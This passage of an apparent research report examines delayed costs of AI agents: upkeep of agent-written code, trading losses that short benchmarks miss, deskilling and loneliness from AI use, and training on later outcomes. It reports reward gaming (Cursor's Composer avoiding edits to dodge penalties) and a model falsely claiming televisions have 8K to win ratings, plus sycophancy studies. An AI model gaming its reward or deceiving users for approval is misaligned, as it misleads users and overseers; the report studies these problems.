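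Suppose the team adopts an agent in month 36, when it spends 46% of its time on new code, and the agent doubles the amount of code the team can write in that time. If the agent's code also takes twice as much work to maintain as human code, each month of writing creates four times as much upkeep as before. Shore calculates that the gain disappears after five months. If the agent's code takes the same work to maintain as human code, the gain lasts 19 months, and by month 86 the team writes less than it would have without the agent.

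Shore argues that, to avoid this, an agent that doubles output has to halve the upkeep of each piece of code. He also mentions that agents could make maintenance faster, but he doesn't work through the numbers. The same arithmetic gives the last two rows of this table.

| Effect of an agent that doubles output from month 36 | Months until output is back to its old level |
|---|---|
| New code costs twice as much to maintain | 5 |
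| New code costs the same to maintain | 19 |
| New code costs half as much to maintain | About 46 |
| All maintenance, including of old code, takes half the time | About 66 |

In the last two cases, the team stays ahead of where it would have been without the agent. Faster maintenance helps most because it also applies to the code that people wrote in the first three years. The team can immediately spend 73% of its time on new code, up from 46%, and its output more than triples.

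But faster maintenance makes the team dependent on the agent. After two years, upkeep takes 57% of the team's time with the agent. If the agent then became unavailable or too expensive, the same upkeep would take 114% of the team's time. Code that is easier to maintain doesn't create this risk, because it stays easy to maintain without the agent.

Real projects don't seem to meet Shore's condition through better code alone. In the projects new to AI that Agarwal and colleagues studied, lines added rose by 77%, so the upkeep of each line would have to fall by about 43% to keep the total the same. Codex had the lowest hazard ratio in Rahman and colleagues' main analysis, with its lines changing at a rate 31% below that of human lines, and Xia and Miller found more repairs. But rates of change are only a rough guide to hours of work. In Shore's model, code stays forever and always needs attention,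 whereas teams delete code, and most lines in Rahman and colleagues' study had not changed by the end of 2025.

### Will better models clean up the old code?

One reply is that today's technical debt hardly matters, because next year's models will repair it cheaply. Some evidence supports this. The AI commits that Liu and colleagues examined removed slightly more code smells (439,817) than they introduced (432,748). In the projects Xia and Miller studied, agents made nearly half of all changes to agent-written lines. Trivedi and Schmitt found that untidy code hinders an agent little on a single task, although they left open whether the effect builds up over years. Models have improved since most of these data were collected, so their repairs should now be better.

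The pattern was the opposite for more serious problems: the same AI commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed, and more errors in program behaviour than they fixed. An agent can find an unused variable with a standard checker, but it may need to know what the program is for to recognise a wrong result. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* recommends keeping earlier tests passing, but this helps only with failures that tests can detect.

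Even a simple repair needs somebody to notice the fault, ask for the fix and check the result. In December 2024, Devin added a web request without a time limit to one project, so the program could wait forever if the other server failed to answer. The fix is a single setting, but it was still missing when Liu and colleagues checked the latest version in 2026. Xia and Miller argue that checking the result is the bottleneck, because agents have made code much faster to write but people still need time to understand it.

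A deployer that relies on repairing agent-written code later can test that plan now by having a current model clean up code an agent wrote a year ago. It can record the computing bill, the hours people spend on review and any new failures. If the total is small, the maintenance debt is small too. If most of the cost is review time, a cheaper model won't reduce it much.

### Who did the repairs

So far, people have done most of the maintenance of agent-written code in public projects. In Rahman and colleagues' follow-up, people made 87.7% of the commits that changed agent code, or 83.7% if commits with an agent as co-author count as the agent's. Xia and Miller found that people made just over half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines. They also found that when the agent-written share of a project rose by ten percentage points, the odds that a human commit the next month was a correction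 rose by about 9%.

These figures don't show who paid those people. Some public projects belong to companies, and there the deployer's own staff do the later upkeep. In an Intel camera library, for example, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined. A maintainer fixed the resulting crash three weeks later.

Bugs in agent-written code can also affect users. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, the coding agent Devin added a reference to a variable that didn't exist. The maintainer removed it 42 days later, and until then anyone who ran that part of the program got an error. When a firm delivers agent-written code to a client, the client's staff may also have to maintain it, unless a repair warranty covers the work.

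In a volunteer-run project, a contributor can submit an agent's patch, get the feature they wanted and leave. The maintainers then look after the code without pay. Their burden is larger than these studies measure, because counting commits leaves out the hours spent reading and discussing code. Rahman and colleagues also followed only merged pull requests, so their data excludes the time volunteers spend reviewing and rejecting agents' patches.

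## Estimating financial losses that arrive after an agent has been judged

The extra upkeep of agent-written code usually comes in small amounts, and a firm can start counting them within months. A financial position, however, can earn a little every month for years and then lose far more in a single day than it earned in all that time. For such a position, past results are a poor guide to future losses.

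### Earning first and losing later

The simplest case is an agent that sells insurance-like contracts, such as protection against a bankruptcy or a stock market crash. The agent collects premiums long before any claims arrive.

Lending has a similar delay, because a borrower pays interest from the first month but may not default for a year or more. Fast growth makes the default rate look lower than it is. Suppose an agent makes 100 loans in its first quarter and doubles the number every quarter, and one loan in ten defaults after a year. At the end of the fifth quarter, the lender has made 3,100 loans and seen ten defaults, a rate of 0.3%. Grouping the loans by the quarter they were made would show the true rate of 10%, because all ten defaults come from the first 100 loans.

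An agent can also borrow for a month at a time at 4% a year and buy a ten-year bond that pays 6%. It earns the difference for as long as it can renew the loan on those terms. If all interest rates then rise by three points, the loan costs 7% while the bond still pays 6%, and the bond's market price falls by about 19%, which is more than nine years of the earlier profit.

Finally, an agent may hold the same assets as many other agents. It gains while they are all buying, but if they all try to sell, few buyers are left.

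### A losing strategy that usually passes

Consider a strategy that earns 1% in most months but has a 1-in-36 chance each month of losing 50%. Its average monthly result is:

(35/36 × 1%) − (1/36 × 50%) ≈ −0.42%

The chance of seeing no crash in n months is (35/36)ⁿ, which is 92% for a 3-month test and 51% for a 24-month test. In about half of two-year tests, the strategy therefore shows a steady gain of 27%. A tester who wanted a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash would have to watch for 107 months, or almost nine years.

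The usual measures of risk miss the possibility of a crash because they use only the months the tester has seen. In three months without a crash, the strategy has no losing months and never falls below an earlier peak. Its Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above a safe interest rate by how much returns vary, is infinite because the returns don't vary. If 20 agents used such strategies in a three-month contest, about 18 would finish with a 3% gain and no losing months, ahead of a sound agent that earned 0.5% a month.

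Testing in several markets at once saves less time than it seems. Watching ten markets for 11 months gives 110 months of data, but crashes tend to hit many markets together, so watching ten calm markets may reveal little more about crash risk than watching one.

### What tests of trading agents cover

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) gave 21 language models live prices and news for 50 trading days, from August to October 2025. All 21 made money on US stocks, with returns between 1.8% and 6.3%, and no portfolio fell more than 3.6% from its peak. Seventeen of the same models lost money on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. GPT-4.1 had the best return on stocks but lost 34% on Polymarket.

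The scores covered total return, Sharpe ratio, volatility, share of profitable days and largest fall from a peak, none of which estimates losses that have not happened yet. The stock traders could not borrow or bet on falling prices, which ruled out several of the risks described above, but agents on Polymarket could still take one of them. One question there was whether Tether, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar, would become insolvent in 2025. An agent that bought "no" at 97 cents would, much like an insurer, gain 3% if Tether survived and lose its whole stake if Tether failed.

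*StockBench* (2025) tests agents on four months of daily trading in large US stocks, without trading costs. The agents rarely beat simple baselines, and one stated limitation is that four months may miss rare but important events.

Alpha Arena, a contest run by the company Nof1 in late 2025, gave each of six models $10,000 to trade cryptocurrencies. It lasted just over two weeks, and four of the six lost money, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. Final balances ranged from $4,126 for GPT-5 to $12,231 for Qwen3 Max, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Ross simulated random trading in *Zero alpha* and found that the models had done no better, so even the winner's gain may have been luck.

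The last column of this table applies the 1-in-36 crash to tests of these lengths.

| Test | Length | Stress during the test | Chance of missing the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveTradeBench | 50 trading days | One sharp one-day fall | 94% |
| StockBench | 4 months | May miss rare events | 89% |
| Alpha Arena | Just over two weeks | A downturn that hurt all six models | 98% |

Replaying past prices allows longer tests, but a model may remember what happened from its training data. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), which tests agents on Chinese shares, warns that long replays routinely overlap with that data. In one check, a model that could see a company's stock code recommended buying more of its shares and called it a defensive blue chip. Given the same numbers without the code, the model declined to trade in all 25 cases.

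Well-known crashes are probably the hardest to use in a fair test. A model trained on accounts of the March 2020 crash may sell in February of a replay, and its good result would reflect memory rather than caution. Live tests avoid this problem but seldom include a crash. Testers can instead invent a crash, or disguise a real one by hiding the names and dates and changing the numbers.

A longer replay doesn't necessarily test for late losses either. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) reports that KellyBench took eight AI systems through the 2023–24 English Premier League season, and that models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lost money on their bets. But a bet on a match settles when the match ends, so the agent soon learns what its bet cost.

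None of these five tests includes loans. A live test of three-year loans would take three years, so a lender would more likely replay old applications whose outcomes it knows. Its records are less likely than famous share prices to be in a model's training data, but they show repayment only for the people it accepted. If an agent approves someone the lender turned down, nobody can say whether that person would have defaulted.

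Few lenders seem to have given agents such decisions. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) found little evidence that firms used advanced AI for core decisions in lending, insurance or trading. Firms held back partly because they thought the risks of unpredictable systems outweighed the gains. But agents are getting closer to these decisions. The Asian Banker reports that the bank DBS has begun to build controls for agents into work such as preparing credit memos.

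### When many agents sell at once

Suppose each of ten firms has an agent that sells all its shares on one day in 100. If the agents act independently, the chance that all ten sell on a given day is negligible. If they use the same model and react to the same news, it could be close to 1 in 100. Testing each agent separately would give the same results in both cases, so it can't reveal the risk that all ten will sell on the same day.

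In LiveTradeBench, Yu and colleagues recorded some similar behaviour among trading agents. On 10 October 2025, when Tesla fell by more than 5% and Amazon and Nvidia by more than 4%, all the agents lost money. Most then moved more of their money into cash, and several gave similar reasons. Human investors also retreat after a fall, so this doesn't show that agents herd more than people do. The test also assumed that the agents' trades were too small to affect prices, so it could not show what would happen if large funds did the same.

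Experiments give some reason to expect less herding. Lee (2026) describes a trading game in which four older language models had to weigh private information against other traders' earlier choices. The models mostly trusted their private information and followed the crowd less than people had when they played the game in a laboratory. But when the researchers explicitly guided the models to maximize profit, the models followed the crowd where that was profitable. Firms will usually ask their trading agents for profit, so the second result may be closer to practice.

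In another set of experiments, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that models relied more on an asset's underlying value than people did and did not produce large bubbles. Their strategies also varied less than people's. These tendencies could make markets calmer in normal times but still lead many agents to make the same mistake at the same time.

Supervisors have so far mostly observed how firms use agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in Britain. Among firms that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. In a June speech,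 *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

Their statements about correlated trading are warnings about what could happen:

- The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, published a consultation report in June 2026. According to The Asian Banker, it warned that reliance on shared models, data and suppliers could push firms towards similar behaviour and make a downturn worse.
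- In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, as Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, reported. By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.
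- IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, issued a toolkit for supervising AI in May 2026. It covers agents but is not binding, Regulation Tomorrow (2026) notes.

There are few documented cases of agents causing late losses. The losses in Alpha Arena appeared within weeks, and the supervisors' warnings are about future harm. The scarcity of cases is weak evidence of safety, because few agents yet trade or lend on their own, and even the crash strategy has a 71% chance of getting through a year unharmed.

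The Bank for International Settlements' *Project Logos*, run with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, simulates a market in which language models manage portfolios. It aims to find out, before a real crash, what makes the agents act alike, how much they amplify stress and how they compare with fixed trading rules. Breeden also raised the possibility of a market-wide switch that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

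The Financial Policy Committee's March record gives an economic reason for such controls: more payment fraud and sharper market swings are externalities, so a firm may ignore them when deciding whether to deploy an agent.

### Estimating losses before they arrive

A tester should first value every position still open when the test ends. Suppose an agent collects $12,000 for a one-year contract that pays out $300,000 if a certain event happens, and the chance of the event is 0.5% a month. After three months without a claim, the agent's cash is up by $12,000. But the chance of a claim in the remaining nine months is about 4.4%, so the expected payout is about $13,200 and the firm should expect a net loss of about $1,200 on the contract. If another firm would charge more than $13,200 to take over the contract, the tester should use that higher figure. For loans, the tester should subtract the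 defaults the lender expects over the remaining term.

The next step is to test the agent under stress. Useful scenarios include a 40% fall in share prices within a week, a tripling of defaults, and a lender's refusal to renew a short-term loan. In another, every other agent sells the same asset first, so the agent being tested gets a much lower price. The agent should keep trading during each scenario, because it may increase the losses, for example by doubling a losing bet. As with the simulated companies, the tester should run the complete agent, because *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that the agent's design affected results in live tests more than the choice of underlying model did.

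Expected shortfall summarises the worst outcomes. At the 95% level, it is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For the crash strategy, the worst 5% of months consist of the 2.8% with a crash and another 2.2% with the normal 1% gain:

(2.8 × 50% − 2.2 × 1%) / 5 ≈ 27%

A more familiar measure, value at risk, is the loss that the strategy exceeds in only 5% of months. Here it shows no loss, because crashes happen in fewer than 5% of months. But expected shortfall also leaves out crashes if the tester calculates it from 24 calm months, so the calculation has to include the stress scenarios, each with an estimated probability.

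Nobody will know those probabilities exactly, but a break-even point can still settle the decision. The crash strategy loses money on average if the monthly chance of a crash is above 1 in 51. Two calm years can't show whether the true chance is 1 in 36 or 1 in 100, so whoever approves the strategy needs other evidence, such as the history of similar markets or the price of insurance against a crash. If the best estimate is 1 in 36, the tester can deduct the expected crash loss from the agent's score even when no crash occurred. A crash month is 51 percentage points worse than a normal one, so the deduction is 51 / 36, or about 1.42 points a month. The score for three calm months then falls from about +3% to about −1.25%.

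Position limits cap the damage if the estimates are wrong. They should apply to the loss in a stress scenario rather than to the money invested, because the agent in the insurance example took in only $12,000 but could lose $288,000. A firm willing to lose 5% of its capital in a crash could put at most 10% into the crash strategy. Separate software should enforce the limit so that the agent can't change it.

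The firm also needs a combined limit for all its agents. If ten agents each stay within a 5% limit but hold the same position, one crash could cost the firm half its capital. Such limits don't protect customers who trade through their own agents. Whether those customers can recover a loss depends partly on their bank's terms.

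## Tracking slow effects on users, skills and institutions

A customer who loses money through a bank's agent can say when it happened, but people who slowly lose a skill or see less of their friends usually can't. Suppose a doctor used to find precancerous growths in 28 of every 100 patients and now finds them in 22. Each examination still seems to go normally, and the patients whose growths she missed go home reassured. If she examines 40 patients in three months, she finds growths in two or three fewer of them than before, which could easily be chance.

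These effects also vary between people, so an average can hide the few who suffer most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. At that rate, there would be 1,500 such people among a million users, but only one or two in a trial of 1,000.

Most of the research covers chat assistants or tools that mark images, not agents. The findings may not transfer to agents, which act for the user, because someone who chats with an assistant still has to act on its answers.

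### Doctors before and after a polyp detector

One measure of a colonoscopy's quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a bowel growth that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas. The clinics used the tool only on some days, so the researchers could compare 795 examinations from the three months before it arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, yet their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

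The tool may not have caused the whole drop. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations. These later patients may have had fewer adenomas, since doctors using the tool found them in only 25.3% of those patients, less than their unaided rate before it arrived. The drop remained after adjusting for age and sex, but that adjustment can't account for every difference between the patients or for busier doctors.

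A Norwegian trial found no such decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Thirteen doctors worked without an AI tool, then with one, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in their 5,013 examinations.

| Doctors | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
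|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance clearly changed between the start and the end. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their starting level, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A modest decline is therefore possible, but probably not one as large as in Poland, where the figure was 0.69. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tools and counted different growths. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using their tool completely, which may have given them time to readjust, while the Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without theirs.

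Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, although the study covered only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill in only one study, the Polish one.

### Learning with help

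AI use can erode the skills of experienced doctors, and it may also keep beginners from acquiring skills in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with programmers learning an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code). According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, 52 mostly junior engineers had 35 minutes to write two features, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz immediately afterwards, taken without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on debugging questions. The assisted group finished the coding about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

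Within the assisted group, results varied with how people used the assistant. Four participants who left all the coding to it were the fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the more capable engineers may have preferred to ask questions. The quiz also came minutes after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

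*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews other trials, some showing positive effects and others negative ones. Some of the results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores vary.

| Participants | Help they received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 school students, in two AI groups and one without AI | A chatbot with no restrictions | Exam scores 17% lower without it |
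| | A chatbot that gave hints instead of solutions | No detectable difference in the exam |
| 120 people | A chatbot with no restrictions | 11 points lower on a surprise test 45 days later |
| 211 people | A general assistant | Unaided scores 0.27 SD higher, with most of the gain remaining after a week |
| 968 people | An AI that assessed and guided their practice in empathic communication | Skill 0.98 SD higher on most measures |

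People seem to learn more when they do the thinking and the AI comments on it than when the AI supplies the answer. Fan calls this a strong explanation but not an established one, because the trials randomised the kind of help people got, not how much of the thinking they did.

### Loneliness, attachment and approval

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from OpenAI and MIT report a four-week trial of ChatGPT's effects on users' social lives. They asked 981 people to use it for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used it longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, so growing loneliness may have led to longer chats instead of the reverse. On average,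 loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't separate ChatGPT's effect from other causes such as holidays.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked the sites in their browsers. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations (SD), and the difference was 0.16 SD two weeks after they could use AI again. The 14-day group also met people in person more often, but their working time and emotional state did not clearly change. Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI.

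The effects are small, and participants knew which group they were in. Dropout was also uneven, with 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group not completing the final survey. Still, 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so the result suggests that a tool can reduce social contact without acting as a companion.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked every weekday for four weeks to one of five versions of a model, ranging from cold to very friendly. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the same weeks, users of the friendly versions grew sadder about ending their conversations.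 A month of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people. Those who discussed personal problems with a model that affirmed their views rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral model. They did not spend less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried an affirming, a neutral and a challenging model, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the affirming one.

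Some trials find no overall effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The two groups showed no overall difference in loneliness or relationships.

None of these trials followed people for much more than a month. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion app Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. The study did not assign anyone to use the app, and only 439 of the 1,182 original participants returned for the second survey.

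### What carries over to agents

There is little research on agents themselves. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, found that 51% work without one when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. This shows that many developers see a trade-off, but it does not show whether they keep their skills. There seem to be no long-term trials yet of people who let an agent shop or run errands for them.

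The findings on learning probably carry over to agents, and the effect could be stronger because agents make full delegation the normal way to work. But delegation also frees time that a developer could spend getting better at design or review. Losing a skill matters only if someone will still need it, for example to check the agent's work or to take over when it fails. Debugging is one such skill, and Shen and Tamkin found the widest gap there.

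The drop in social contact could also occur with agents, since they take on tasks that people used to discuss with colleagues. Attachment is less likely to matter for an agent that edits code in the background than for one that chats in a friendly voice all day.

Institutions are affected when many such changes add up. Fan cites early studies in which firms that adopted AI hired fewer junior staff. A firm that gives its junior work to an agent saves wages now but may later need experienced people it hasn't trained. It can recruit them from a competitor, which will then have paid for their training. If every firm stops training juniors, the whole industry runs short of experienced people. A worker whose skills have stalled may be harmed only when she looks for another job, long after her employer has saved the money.

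### Approval now and welfare later

Chat models learn largely from people's judgements of single replies. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that these judgements leave out the effects of repeated use. They call this problem alignment myopia. The short horizon is in the feedback developers collect, rather than in an agent's choices, as in horizon myopia.

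They argue that such training assumes a user's current preferences are a good guide to what will benefit them. Relief, ease and speed are immediate, so they raise a reply's rating. A weaker skill or a neglected friendship develops later, over many conversations, so no single rating reflects it. Training then favours replies that feel good even when the habit they encourage is harmful. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise.

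In *Position*, a paper calling for models optimised for well-being, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest is really interested. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be reasonable. Repeated for weeks, it can delay an honest look at the situation, but a rater who sees only one exchange has no reason to mark it down. Ratings are easy to collect and arrive at once, whereas measuring later welfare requires follow-up and gives a sparse, noisy signal. Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer at least one optional mode that they judge by later outcomes such as regret or progress towards a goal. Providers would use follow-up surveys first for evaluation and, once the surveys were validated, for training.

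The trials support part of this argument. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial liked a friendly model less after a month than their first-session ratings suggested, and participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial preferred the kind of model that left others less satisfied with their social lives. But neither trial shows that training on ratings caused lasting harm, and Denton and colleagues say such training is not the only cause of the risks they describe.

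Measuring effects over a longer period doesn't help if developers measure the wrong thing. Denton and colleagues point out that developers of recommender systems moved from counting clicks to measuring "long-term value", which in practice often meant whether users kept coming back. An office agent might score well on renewals because its users can no longer manage without it.

Some people may also knowingly prefer the present benefit. An engineer who needs a library once has little reason to master it, and a lonely person may reasonably care more about company tonight than about a small effect next month. This objection is strongest where people can see what they are giving up, but the Polish doctors could hardly have noticed a few missed adenomas each.

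A provider that optimises for long-term welfare has to decide what welfare is, and users may not agree. An agent that makes an employee write her own report so that she learns from it is paternalistic if she only wants the report. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose whether a model does the task, thinks it through with them or challenges them, and let them overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. But measuring a change is less intrusive than steering people away from it. An employer can tell staff how delegation affects their skills and leave the choice to them.

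As with code that other people keep editing, it is hard to isolate the agent's effect on a user's mood and abilities, which also depend on colleagues, health and much else. A study therefore needs to compare users with similar people who did not use the agent.

### Following people with and without the agent

Suppose a company wants to know whether a coding agent affects its developers' ability to find bugs. It could test them on this schedule, using new problems each time.

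| When | What to measure | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent arrives | Bug-finding without AI, contact with colleagues, well-being | To know the starting level |
| Month 1 | The same, plus output and satisfaction with the agent | To collect early signs |
| Months 3, 6 and 12 | The same | To catch gradual change |
| After a further month without the agent | Bug-finding without AI | To see whether a lost skill returns |

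The company also needs a group without the agent. It can draw lots so that half its teams get the agent now and the rest a year later. Assigning whole teams is better than assigning individuals, because colleagues share code and habits. The company then compares how the two groups changed, as Agarwal and colleagues did with software projects. If average scores rise from 60 to 64 with the agent and from 60 to 70 without it, the effect is 4 − 10 = −6 points. A company that tested only the agent's users would have reported a 4-point improvement.

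The comparison group must not have been exposed to the tool. In the Polish clinics, the adenoma detection rate was 2.9 percentage points higher in later examinations with AI than in later ones without it. The same doctors did both, so if exposure to AI had weakened their unaided work, part of that difference came from their lower baseline. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could have inflated the benefits reported in earlier randomised trials.

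Where everyone already uses an agent, the company can follow Zhao and colleagues' approach and remove it from some people for a few weeks. It should keep measuring after the break ends. In their trial, people who took a two-week break felt more competent and more in control of their lives than those who took a one-day break, but this difference became clear only at the follow-up two weeks after the break.

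If the developers who struggle most without the agent resign or skip the tests, the average for those who remain will look too good. The company should report how many people dropped out of each group and how the result would change if they had scored badly. It should also show the spread of results. It should keep individual scores from managers, because staff will otherwise have good reason to avoid the test.

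With one measurement per person, a study needs about 63 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 SD, and about 1,570 for a difference of 0.10 SD, like the one in loneliness. Assigning whole teams instead of individuals raises both numbers. Most companies could therefore detect only a large loss of skill, and would have to pool data with others to find a small one.

### Predicting the long term from early measurements

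A provider that updates its agent every few months can't wait two years for each result. It can instead use surrogates, which are early measurements that stand in for long-term outcomes. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang, 2019) shows how to combine several surrogates into one prediction of the long-term outcome.

The method needs two sets of data. Older records contain people's early measurements S, their background X (such as age and experience) and the long-term outcome Y. The new trial contains S and X for people with and without the agent, but Y has not happened yet. The researcher first uses the old records to work out the average outcome for each combination of early measurements and background:

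h(s, x) = average Y among people with S = s and X = x

This prediction is the surrogate index. The researcher calculates it for everyone in the trial and compares the groups:

Estimated long-term effect = average h with the agent − average h without it

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. Employment figures from the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

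The estimate is right under three conditions. The agent must be assigned at random, or the groups must be comparable for some other reason. The relationship between early measurements and later outcomes must be the same in the old records as in the trial. The agent must affect the long-term outcome only through the surrogates, so that people with the same early measurements and background have the same expected outcome whether or not they used it.

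This last condition can easily fail for skills. Suppose a company's old records show that developers' unaided test scores after two years averaged 40 points, plus 2 points for each bug they fixed per week in their third month. In the new trial, developers without the agent fix 10 bugs a week and those with it fix 15. The index predicts scores of 60 and 70, a 10-point gain from the agent.

But the old developers improved because fixing bugs gave them practice. If the agent's users fix only 4 of their 15 bugs themselves, and learn only from those, their scores will average 40 + 2 × 4 = 48, so the true effect is a loss of 12 points. The number of bugs fixed doesn't capture the reduction in practice.

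In the trial with school students in Fan's review, the unrestricted chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. Anyone who had used practice scores as a surrogate for exam scores would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

A better surrogate in the example is the number of bugs each developer fixes alone, which predicts 48 and 60 and so gives the right answer. An unaided test in month 3 would also help, if the old records include one. The company can check its choice by using month-3 measurements to predict month-12 scores and comparing the predictions with both groups' actual scores. If the month-12 predictions are wrong, the company shouldn't trust the surrogate to predict scores in the second year.

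## Training agents on what happened later

An early measurement can help a company anticipate a later cost, but the measurement changes the agent only if the cost is part of the reward. Developers can add the cost to the reward in four ways, and they can combine them.

| Method | What enters the reward | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The real outcome | The delay, and other causes of the outcome |
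| Simulate | An outcome that a program or another model generates | Errors in the simulation |
| Charge at the end | The estimated future cost of what the agent leaves behind | Setting the price |
| Reward future options | How easily later tasks could start from there | Choosing the later tasks |

### Waiting for users to react

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its coding agent Composer on how real users respond to the agent's work. Most sessions are short, so the feedback arrives soon. The company plans to learn from longer sessions.

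An agent can also game a reward based on real outcomes. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The share of sessions with edits fell until Cursor's staff noticed and changed the reward.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a training method in which the only later feedback is the user's next message. Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph, and complains. The method shows the model the complaint, checks which words of the first reply become less likely, and trains the model to produce those words less often.

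Some methods described as using "hindsight" rely only on information from within the episode. *RELACE* (2026), for example, re-evaluates each action using the run's final observation. This can help trace a failure to a particular step, but it adds no information about what happens in the following month. Waiting a year for each batch's outcomes would stall training, so developers who want to train on later consequences usually have to simulate them.

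### Simulating what the user finds out later

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that a rating given straight after a conversation with a chatbot depends on what the rater expects to happen next, and that the chatbot's reply shapes this expectation. In one of their examples, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. A model trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two of them did. A chatbot that makes this claim will get a high rating, because the shopper leaves expecting a good purchase.

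Their remedy is hindsight feedback, a judgement that comes after the consequences are known. Exposing people to real bad purchases would be slow and unethical, so their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, generates the consequences:

1. A simulated shopper asks the chatbot about three products and buys one or none.
2. A language model acting as the simulator reveals whether the purchase meets the shopper's need.
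3. The shopper compares this service with another one and picks the better.
4. Training favours the replies that led to the preferred service.

The second step removes the reward for lying. The simulator's prompt can leave out the conversation, so a false claim about a television can't improve the simulated outcome.

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how far ahead the judge needs to see. If the judge sees N steps of consequences, the measured difference between two chatbots is within this distance of the true difference:

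γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

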